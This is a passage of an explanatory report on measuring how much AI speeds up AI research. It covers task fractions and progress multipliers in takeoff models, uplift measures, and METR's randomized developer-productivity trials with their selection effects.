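# Empirical evidence for calibrating automated task fractions and AI research speedup multipliers

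## Task fractions and speedup multipliers as quantities to measure

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. An AI takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes substantially to AI research. Such a model centres on a feedback loop. Researchers use computing power ("compute") to run experiments in search of better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. Better algorithms lead to more capable AI systems, which take over or speed up some of the research, so the next improvement arrives sooner.

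Modellers represent AI's contribution to research as either an automated task fraction or a progress multiplier. An automated task fraction is the share of AI research work that AI does in place of people. A progress multiplier is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress, compared with the same people and compute without that assistance. Researchers can't observe either quantity directly, so they infer them from evidence such as trials, surveys and usage logs. Most of this evidence measures something slightly different from the quantities used in the models.

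### How each input enters a model

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses a task fraction as an input. Its basic quantity is effective compute, which is the compute used to train an AI system multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. According to the survey of earlier models in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that automates 20% of them and AI that automates 100%. His best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000.

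At each step of the simulation, the level of effective compute determines the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. That fraction, together with the compute for experiments and for running AI workers, determines the total input to research. A growth equation from economics converts research input into better algorithms, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Better algorithms and larger training runs raise effective compute, which raises the automated fraction in the next step. GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, handles automation in the same way. Davidson's later work also models task automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity (growth that runs to infinity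 in finite time) within six years.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which underlies the AI 2027 scenario of fast AI progress, uses a progress multiplier instead. A company's multiplier is N if the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with post-2024 AI would take N weeks without any such AI. The forecast sets out four milestones, from a superhuman coder (an AI system that does any coding task in AI research as well as the best human engineer, but much faster and more cheaply) to artificial superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long people alone would take to cross it with a fixed stock of chips. The simulation uses the multiplier to shorten that time, and the multiplier rises as the gap closes.

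Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers at the four milestones are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, and otherwise a median of four years for people working without AI to cross it. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25 along the way, the median crossing time in the simulation falls to about 0.3 years, so most of the speed in the forecast comes from the multiplier.

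Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier also covers only algorithmic progress, and its definition excludes significant growth in compute from both sides of the comparison. They attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, so when the multiplier is high, they expect overall progress to speed up by only about half as much as algorithmic progress.

AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with a new model in December 2025, and the change showed how much the results depend on this input. The new median date for the full automation of coding is three to five years later, in significant part because the new model has AI speeding up research less before full automation. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did, which is a little worrying for anyone who wants to calibrate these models against data.

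### What counts as automated

The word "automated" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they give different fractions for the same laboratory at the same time. Suppose a team needs a script that loads training data. The task could count as automated if AI is able to write the script, whether or not anyone has asked it to. It could also count if an engineer uses AI on the script, editing and testing along the way, or only if AI writes, tests and runs the script without supervision.

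Davidson counts the tasks that AI can "readily" perform, meaning those for which less than a year of engineering and reorganisation would make using AI profitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what AI can do from actual replacement. It uses "automatability" to mean that AI can make improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers at equal cost, and notes that companies might still employ people because of slow diffusion or regulation.

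Some models assume that AI does every task it can do. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes its key variable *f* as the fraction of automatable tasks in one place and the fraction of automated tasks in another. The two fractions are equal in the model because people work only on tasks that AI cannot do, and they move to those tasks at once. In a real laboratory the difference could be large. Engineers might consult an AI system on nearly every task but still check every result, so the fraction of tasks with AI use would be close to 100% while the unsupervised fraction would be near zero. AI Futures Project's model uses a definition at the strict end of the range, an "automated coder" that could replace a project's entire coding staff.

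The automated task fraction also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a week of research consists of nine one-hour tasks and one 31-hour task. If AI does only the nine short tasks, it does 90% of the tasks but 22.5% of the hours (9 out of 40). Only the share of hours indicates how much time the team has saved. A count of tasks will usually overstate AI's contribution, because current systems do better on short tasks than on long ones.

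Tasks can also be weighted by measures other than hours. Davidson weights them by economic value, and studies of the wider economy often use wages. Weights based on hours also change as AI automates tasks. Once AI has taken over the nine short tasks, people spend all their remaining time on the long one, and a time diary from that week would show no automated work. Anyone using a task fraction in a takeoff model therefore has to specify which year's mix of tasks it refers to, and the natural choice is the mix from before AI.

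### From a faster task to faster progress

A speedup on one task usually produces a smaller speedup in overall output. An engineer who writes code three times as fast does not get three times as much done, because coding is only part of the job. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total effective output, excluding compute. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, makes this distinction in a note on code output at Anthropic, writing that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research.

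Algorithmic progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments need compute and faster researchers have no more chips than before. AI progress as a whole speeds up by less still, because it also depends on how fast companies enlarge their training runs. For these reasons, *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that AI makes engineering at OpenAI 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from a larger speedup claimed for an Anthropic model, and estimates that a fourfold acceleration of labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

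METR's simple model has an explicit formula for the middle of the chain, in which research output equals labour raised to one power times compute raised to another. The ranges METR assumes imply a labour exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. Doubling labour with the same compute would then raise research output by 7% to 27%, and quadrupling it would raise output by 14% to 62%. Redwood's 1.75 is above that range, even though it refers to overall progress, which should respond less. Part of the gap may arise because Redwood considers each person working faster, while METR's formula treats automation as adding people to the remaining tasks, which raises output less than speeding people up. Neither figure is based on measurement, and METR calls its parameter values "basically educated guesses".

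Kokotajlo and Lifland go through the same links for their superhuman coder, and it is worth following them because the steps are so explicit. They suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. Waiting for experiments, discussing results and deciding what to try next stay about as slow as before. What the research gains comes mainly from a better use of compute:

- The company can throw all its chips at its most valuable project for a while, since the code for the next experiment is ready almost at once (a factor of 1.5 to 3).
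- Teams can redesign experiments to run at smaller scale (1.2 to 2).
- AI coders catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2).
- Experiments can be more elaborate, with more variables in each (1.1 to 1.5).
- Against this, copies of one system share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1).

The factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. They therefore estimate that a hundredfold speedup on coding produces a fivefold speedup of algorithmic progress. They say this is a guess, and there is a reason to distrust the method. When they extend the same list of factors to the superhuman AI researcher, the product is 417, which they reject as too high in favour of 25. Multiplying seven factors compounds small optimistic errors in each.

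### Three measures of uplift

So far the chain assumes that people do the same work with AI as without it. They don't. When AI makes some task cheap, people do more of that task, and this shift of working time is task substitution. As a result, the question of how much more productive AI makes someone has several correct answers. METR separates three of them in a note on uplift (the factor by which AI raises a person's output or speed):

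- Uplift on old tasks is a speed uplift for the tasks a person would do on a typical day before AI was available. It is the time those tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the person chooses once AI is available. Some of these may not involve AI at all.
- Uplift in value compares the worth of a person's total output with and without AI, after the person has rearranged the day to suit.

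In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day producing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so the day now yields four documents and eight pull requests. Measured on the old tasks, the uplift is 33%, because work that took eight hours would now take six. Measured on the new tasks, it is 50%, because work that now takes eight hours would have taken twelve without AI. The uplift in value lies between the two. It is 41% if the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, as METR supposes for illustration.

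Under simplifying assumptions, uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and at most as large as uplift on new tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this for a person who divides a fixed amount of time to get the most value, assuming that doubling every kind of output doubles the value. The engineer example shows roughly why. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix of tasks and do 33% more of each, so the best mix must raise value by at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have produced the new mix at two thirds of its size (1 divided by 1.5). The old day's work must have been worth at least that much, or the engineer would have chosen differently, so value cannot have risen by more than 50%. Economists have known the same result for price indices since the 1920s, with falling prices in place of falling task times.

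When AI speeds up one task a lot, the bounds get further apart. In a more extreme case from METR's note, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. For the same person on the same day, uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

The extreme case is what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of the two began to build personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once it could produce a working app in one attempt, turning months of work into minutes. He had built practically no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the time they would have taken. For Cadillac tasks, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that these tasks help explain why workers report feeling two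 to ten times as productive while economic statistics show only modest growth.

The ordering has limits. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised its assumptions about value, as Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents* reports; the authors acknowledged that they had simplified, but replied that the main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. METR itself lists more practical problems. People allocate time by the speedup they perceive, which may be wrong, and they sometimes use AI while they learn it even though it makes them less productive. Either effect, if strong enough, could reverse the ordering.

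Substitution can also happen within a task category, where it is harder to see. METR's example is a study by Tamkin and McCrory, which estimates that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. The study assumes that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is more likely too high than too low, even though the list of tasks dates from before AI, which would suggest a lower bound. A category such as "prepare memos and reports" contains many kinds of work, and people use Claude for the kinds it is good at, so the 80% saving may not apply to the rest of the category.

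### Elasticity of substitution and Amdahl's law

How far the three measures lie apart depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At zero it cannot: four documents and eight pull requests are worth no more than four and four. At very high values any kind of work will do, and a sensible person drops everything except the task AI has made fastest. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the standard formula. Suppose AI makes some tasks β times as fast, those tasks took a share *s* of a person's time before AI, and the elasticity is ε. Total output for the same hours then rises by the factor

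$$\left((1-s)+s\,\beta^{\,\varepsilon-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula has to be replaced by its limit, β to the power *s*. This applies to METR's first example, where doubling the speed of pull request work that takes up half the day gives a multiplier of the square root of 2, which is the 41% increase above.

Amdahl's law is the case of zero elasticity. It comes from computing, where it says how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

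$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/\beta}$$

Even if the sped-up part takes no time, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*). If AI does half the hours instantly, the person gets through at most twice as much. In the earlier week of ten tasks, the sped-up tasks made up 22.5% of the hours, so the limit is 1.29. Using their 90% share of the task count instead would wrongly give a limit of 10.

Cunningham works out what a fivefold speedup on a tenth of a person's time is worth at different elasticities. It matters a good deal whether the tenth comes from before or after the person had AI:

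| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the 10% share dates from before AI | Gain if the 10% share dates from after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The columns mirror each other because people change how much time they spend on a task when AI speeds it up. If the elasticity is below 1, they spend less time on it, so a task that takes a tenth of the day after AI took a much larger share before. If the elasticity is above 1, they spend more. Cunningham guesses that language models mostly speed up substitutes. He now does in eight hours what would once have taken 16, but much of that work is fact checks and literature reviews he would otherwise have skipped, so he puts his real gain far below a doubling. Someone who saw the time shares both before and after AI could work out the elasticity and, from it,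 the gain. However, Cunningham warns against assuming a single constant elasticity when time savings are large, since how people respond when a task gets twice as fast may be a poor guide to how they respond when it gets a hundred times as fast.

Takeoff models differ on the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. METR's simple model assumes no substitution, as a deliberately cautious choice, while the AI Futures Project's model allows a little. A separate elasticity, between labour and experimental compute, determines how soon a shortage of chips holds back a much larger AI workforce. Whitfill and a co-author tried to estimate this second elasticity from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

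Kokotajlo and Lifland reject one common use of Amdahl's law, the argument that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Their counterexample is an AI that does not help with running experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but is far better than people at choosing which experiments to run. Progress could then more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Their objection is logically sound, since Amdahl's law assumes that AI changes only how long tasks take and not what they are worth. But the gain then depends on how much better the experiments are, and time savings provide very little evidence about that, though they can show how many more experiments a laboratory runs.

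### What a calibration needs

A takeoff model needs an estimate of the current automated task fraction, *f*. For its simple model, METR put *f* between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a labour speedup of 1.33 to 2 under Amdahl's law. METR suggests three ways to improve on this guess: analysing transcripts of real work with coding agents and judging how hard each task was, running randomized trials, and asking employees of AI companies how much faster they work with AI.

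Calibration also needs the trend in the automated fraction *f*, which may well matter more than its present value. In METR's model, a parameter sets how much better software must become before the automated fraction rises from 50% to 73%. The assumed range is a factor of about 4.5 to about 67. When METR varied its parameters one at a time, slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research delayed the date of 99% automation the most. The other parameters, including the present value of *f*, had modest effects.

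Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They ask when AI progress would accelerate on its own, with no growth in people or chips, and find that this depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Under their assumptions, the threshold is a 15% increase in research effort per index point. For comparison, they note that engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift from a recent Claude model, whereas the effect in February 2025 was not clearly above zero. Spread over a 16-point rise in the index, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point.

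That 9% is rough even by the standards of the field. It uses the 16 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but the fourfold figure for Claude Mythos Preview. The fourfold figure is also self-reported, and the authors think it is very likely too high. It measures labour uplift, and research effort as a whole should rise by less. All three problems make the true average lower than 9%. However, an average over more than a year can hide a steep rise at the end, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is growing. METR (2026), a short note by two of the paper's authors, calls this link from capability to the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain in the model.

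The comparison with work done without AI is the hardest part to measure. The weights in the task fraction and the denominator of the progress multiplier both depend on it. No company runs a parallel version of its AI research without AI, so the comparison is with a hypothetical project, which has to be defined carefully. Kokotajlo and Lifland let this project study AI systems in its experiments and use them in fixed roles such as producing training data, since otherwise there would be no AI research left to compare. They also give it the human staff the company would have hired if past growth had continued, so that layoffs caused by AI do not distort the baseline.

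Researchers can approximate the comparison between work with and without AI by assigning AI at random, by asking people to imagine working without it, or by extending a trend from before it was useful. Modeling the trend, however, requires measuring the extra research effort a somewhat better AI provides over the previous one, rather than over no AI at all. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call for randomized trials that vary how capable the AI is.

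## METR's randomized trials of developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to randomize when they may use it. METR has run two such trials, both with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from early 2025, developers took longer with AI than without it but believed it had sped them up. In the second, which began in August 2025, the estimates shifted towards a speedup. But by then a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR considers the data unreliable.

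### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to its code. The projects were about ten years old, had over a million lines of code and set high standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

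Each developer sent METR a list of real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that looked likely to take more than about two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether AI would be allowed on that task. The developers completed 136 tasks on which they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and 110 on which they could not use generative AI. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested.

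The tasks were listed before randomization, so AI could change how long a task took but not what counted as a task. Earlier experiments mostly found gains, but under easier conditions. In GitHub's test of Copilot, programmers with the tool finished 55.8% faster. Google measured a 21% speedup among 96 of its developers, but *Echoes of AI* (2025) notes that the effect was not significant after controlling for proficiency and familiarity with the task. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives a range of 21% to 56% for such trials. However, the tasks were artificial. GitHub's was a very basic web server, and AI systems have probably seen many like it in training. Studies of real work found 14% to 51% more output, but they counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which AI can increase without anyone getting more done.

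Becker and Rush's team estimated the effect with a regression on the logarithm of time, so that the effect of AI comes out as a percentage and not as a number of minutes:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI} + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast makes the estimate more precise because it accounts for much of the difference between big and small tasks. It does not bias the estimate, because the developers made their forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI on the task. The percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1.

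Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A plain comparison of average times shows a larger slowdown, 34%, because the tasks done with AI happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Adjusting for this difference of about 9% reduces the slowdown to roughly 22%, close to the regression's 19%.

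### Believed and measured speedup

Most forecasters had expected AI to speed the developers up, not slow them down. METR had asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and on average both groups expected AI to cut the time by more than a third. The developers themselves forecast a smaller reduction, and after the trial they estimated that AI had cut their times by about as much as they had forecast. The table converts each figure into a speed uplift (time without AI divided by time with it).

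| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The evidence for a gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect is stronger than the evidence for a slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, so AI may have made little difference to these developers, but the 20% speedup they believed they got is far outside the interval. METR considered presenting only this gap, without dwelling on whether AI had sped developers up or slowed them down. The published paper (METR, 2025) leads with the slowdown, and most of the public discussion also focused on it.

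The developers' time forecasts correlated fairly well with the times they later recorded (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some sense of which tasks AI would help with most, although they overestimated the savings across the board. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving grew, and AI did not slow them down on the roughly one-third of tasks for which they forecast the largest savings.

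It is unclear why. Nate Rush, one of the two lead researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the trial does not really address the question. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, the programmer Patrick McKenzie suggested that people lose track of time when absorbed in programming. That may be part of it, but Becker replied that these developers had written down a forecast before each task and the actual time after it. They therefore had better records to judge from than almost anyone who answers a survey about AI and productivity.

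The gap matters for takeoff models because one of the easiest ways to estimate AI's effect on AI research is to ask researchers how much faster they work. Becker told McKenzie that the trial is a reason not to put much faith in such numbers. He called self-reports unreliable but, because the experiment was small, did not go as far as calling them systematically too high. The developers in this trial believed AI had multiplied their speed by 1.25, but the measured multiplier was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing other people's self-reports by 1.5 would be a crude correction, since the error may differ for other people, tools or questions.

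### Why AI slowed these developers

A slowdown is surprising because developers were allowed, but not required, to use AI, and could have stopped if they noticed that work was taking them longer with it. They kept using it on tasks where it slowed them down because they were overoptimistic and thought it was helping.

This is one of 21 possible explanations that Becker and colleagues checked against recordings, interviews and subsets of the data. They judged five likely, ten unclear and six unlikely. The other four likely explanations concern why AI helped so little in this setting.

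Familiarity with the code was one factor in the slowdown. AI slowed developers more on tasks where they rated their own experience highly, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One maintainer of a specialised part of a codebase said there was no way the AI agent could do better than him. By contrast, a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps in managing code) for the first time thought he would have needed three more hours without AI. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) likewise argues that the trial as a whole paired AI with the people it had the least advantage over.

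The large size of the repositories also made AI less helpful. Developers reported that AI made stray edits in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. AI also lacked maintainers' unwritten knowledge, such as that an odd-looking line has to stay because older programs depend on it.

Finally, the AI was not reliable enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI-written code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. On the recorded tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes losing some of the speedup to repeatedly fixing the same small breaches of coding conventions. The participant writes that stored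 instructions for the AI could have prevented much of this, but admits to having been too lazy to write them.

Each of these comparisons is weak when taken alone, since dividing 246 tasks into groups leaves few in each, and the paper warns against leaning on any one of them. METR had better evidence against the explanations that blame the measurements:

- On tasks with usable recordings, the length of the recordings gives a slowdown of 25%, against 24% from the times that developers reported.
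- For the roughly 12% of tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end, METR had to fill in the time after review. Extreme assumptions in either direction move the result only to 14% or 23%.
- Developers who used much the same editor with and without AI still slowed down by 24%.
- Developers who finished every task they had committed to slowed down by 21%.
- METR found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Such cases would pull the measured effect towards zero, whichever direction it had.

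### Objections to the first trial

The most common objection is that the developers had not yet learned to use the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and the quarter of developers who sped up included the one with the most Cursor experience. Willison (2025), a programmer who raised this objection in a blog post, guesses that AI-assisted programming has a steep learning curve and that people get slower while they learn.

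Rush replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience with their tools, so inexperience cannot explain this study's different result. Over 90% of the developers had used language models before, and reviewers who saw the design before the result was known had worried only about prompting skill. The experts who forecast a large speedup also knew how experienced the developers were. The data on learning partly support him. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made no difference. METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

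The trial cannot rule out a gain that comes only after hundreds of hours of experience with AI. METR did measure a speedup beyond 50 hours, but it came from a single developer, and Rush conceded that the study doesn't really address such long experience. He also raised a problem that will grow over time: heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it. A trial would then show a larger speedup even if the AI had not improved, because developers would be slower without it. That speedup would be the wrong number for a progress multiplier, which compares AI-assisted research with research by people who never had AI and so never lost skills by using it.

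Paying developers by the hour may also have biased the result, because it gave them little reason to hurry and AI gave them extra chances to idle while it generated code. One developer said he spent such waits on Twitter, and the recordings show somewhat more idle time when AI was available. METR responds that a bonus per task could have led developers to split tasks up or lower their standards, and it expects that hourly pay had little effect beyond persuading people to take part. Since the rate was the same with and without AI, it could distort the result only by encouraging developers to waste more time in one condition than in the other.

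The developers also knew when they were using AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* considers this the only significant departure from the ideal design, and an unavoidable one, because nobody can make a placebo coding assistant. Several developers said taking part had led them to overuse AI. METR found no clear difference between developers who used AI as they normally would and those who experimented or used it as much as possible, but with 16 developers the study could have detected only a very large difference.

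The work done with AI might have been slower but better or more extensive. Developers wrote more code on tasks with AI, though this does not mean they accomplished more, and those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others. Reviewers asked for slightly more changes after AI-assisted work, judging by the time spent on them (15 minutes, against 9 without AI), but the difference was not significant. AI may also have made the work less tiring, as some developers said, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Rush told Davison that the trial measured time, which is only one aspect of productivity. Someone who takes 19% longer on a task but has energy left for another might get more done in a week, which a trial of single tasks would not detect.

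None of these objections weakens the result much for the developers METR studied. They matter much more when anyone applies the result to other settings. METR itself advised against doing that, saying that small new projects or unfamiliar code could well see large speedups. The revised paper added selection bias to its list of possible explanations, since developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up. This bias was a minor concern in early 2025, but it became the main problem in the next trial.

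### The trial begun in August 2025

METR wanted to know how the effect was changing as AI improved, so it started a larger trial with newer tools. It collected data from 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller, newer and less mature. As before, developers described each task, METR assigned it at random to AI or no AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. METR now paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

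| Group | Change in time with AI (interval) | Speed uplift (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no effect. Posts online reported that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects this misreading. The posts also got the arithmetic wrong, since taking 18% less time means working 22% faster.

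The estimated speed uplift was 0.84 for all 16 of the original developers in early 2025 and 1.22 for the ten who returned for the later trial. A rough calculation from the two intervals, treating the samples as independent, puts the difference at a little over two standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the samples are not independent, since the ten were among the original 16. The ten had also agreed to work without AI half the time, so they may be developers who depend on it less.

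The new developers' smaller measured gain is puzzling, because the first trial suggested that AI helps most in small, young projects, and the new group had more of these. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be noise. It could also mean that the developers and tasks with the largest gains never entered the data, as METR suspects.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. METR found selection effects among both developers and tasks. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, so METR lost the people who expected the most from AI. One developer from the first trial, when asked to take part again, was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up.

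When METR surveyed the developers who did sign up, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One explained that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, since it would be painful if he were assigned to do them without AI.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose AI makes no difference to eight of a developer's ten tasks and cuts each of the other two from 20 hours to 2. METR's regression averages the proportional savings across tasks, so it should show that AI reduces time by about 37% if the developer submits all ten. It would show no effect if the developer held back the two on which AI helps.

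This is why METR believes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. It also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers are likely to be the most active users of AI. Time savings are also the poorest measure of value for the tasks that people hold back. Someone who refuses to spend 20 hours on a task that takes 2 hours with AI may never have done it before AI, in which case AI has not saved them 18 hours. The trial has shifted towards tasks that people would still do without AI, so its estimate is closer to uplift on old tasks, one of the three measures of uplift. Under the usual assumptions, uplift on old tasks is a lower bound on uplift in value.

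METR had made the selection problem worse by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with slower work without AI. METR thinks that rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection and that the lower pay contributed. It cannot separate the two effects with this data, because newer AI and lower pay arrived in the same trial.

The data on tasks that entered the trial also had problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers drop the hardest of these tasks, the average time without AI falls and the trial underestimates how much AI helps. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

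By late 2025, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work on a task unattended for a while. Developers often did unrelated work while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken. If the agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends another 10 minutes on instructions and checks, the task has taken 10 minutes of labour or 50 minutes of elapsed time. Developers who report elapsed time will seem slow even though they got other work done. METR considered this less severe than the problem of missing people and tasks, but it will get worse as agents work for longer without help.

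Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### An independent reanalysis

METR published the data, and a blogger who writes as TFD used them to look for variation behind the averages. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% time saving across the whole sample. If selection is hiding large gains, the gains within the sample should also vary and be larger on the kinds of task that developers are tempted to withhold from the experiment.

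TFD first separated the tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. AI reduced time by 12% on those tasks and by 5% on the rest. This pattern would be expected if developers can tell which tasks suit AI, as they could in the first trial. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and gives no confidence intervals.

To compare developers, TFD fitted a model that estimates a separate AI effect for each person but pulls the estimates towards the average, which reduces the influence of a few lucky tasks. The average time saving in this model was 7%, and the highest for any developer was 25%, a 1.33x speedup.

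TFD then guessed what the missing data might have looked like, assuming that half of the sample is missing and that this half resembles the most favourable cases in the data. The calculation adds the 7-point gap between the two kinds of task to the overall average and, separately, to the top developer's figure, then averages the results with the unadjusted figures. This gives a time saving of about 20%, or a speedup of 1.25x. TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards high speedups and does not present the result as a best guess.

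TFD's calculation assumes that half the tasks are missing, which is a stronger assumption than it appears. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, and the share of tasks they held back could be much smaller. The calculation is also too cautious in one respect, because it takes the largest gains from within the sample. If developers avoided tasks that AI would speed up tenfold, those tasks are not in the data, and no reanalysis can recover them. TFD's 20% is best read as showing that moderate selection could turn a measured gain of 6% into one several times as large, not as an upper limit on the gain.

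### METR's options for a new design

METR lists six ways to continue, most of which avoid one source of bias but introduce another. The smallest change from the present design would be to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. These would keep the random assignment of real tasks and might persuade more people to comply. The change would help if developers can tolerate a week without AI more easily than several months without it, though the keenest AI users might still refuse.

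METR could also give developers a fixed task and have them do it with or without AI. This would prevent developers from holding back tasks, but the experiment would no longer use their own projects, which was the main advance over earlier trials. The result would also depend heavily on the task chosen, since a small new program would favour AI and an obscure bug in an old codebase would favour the maintainer.

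Another option is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each participant works either always with AI or always without it. This would reduce task selection effects, and it should make parallel agents easier to handle, because one can compare a whole week's output instead of only the time per task. But the chance of being assigned to work without any AI would deter even more people from taking part, and comparing different people requires a larger sample than comparing tasks done by the same person.

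The remaining options do not randomly assign AI use. METR plans to study records of how developers use AI, ranging from public statistics, such as the share of GitHub changes written by Claude Code (about 4%, according to METR), to detailed transcripts. METR is also still building tests of what agents can do alone. Although it has documented how wrong self-reports can be, it remains hopeful about carefully worded questionnaires combined with studies of how people spend their time, and has since surveyed technical workers. METR appears to have published no further randomized trial by October 2026, and neither of its two trials covers models released since early that year.

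### What the trials offer a takeoff model

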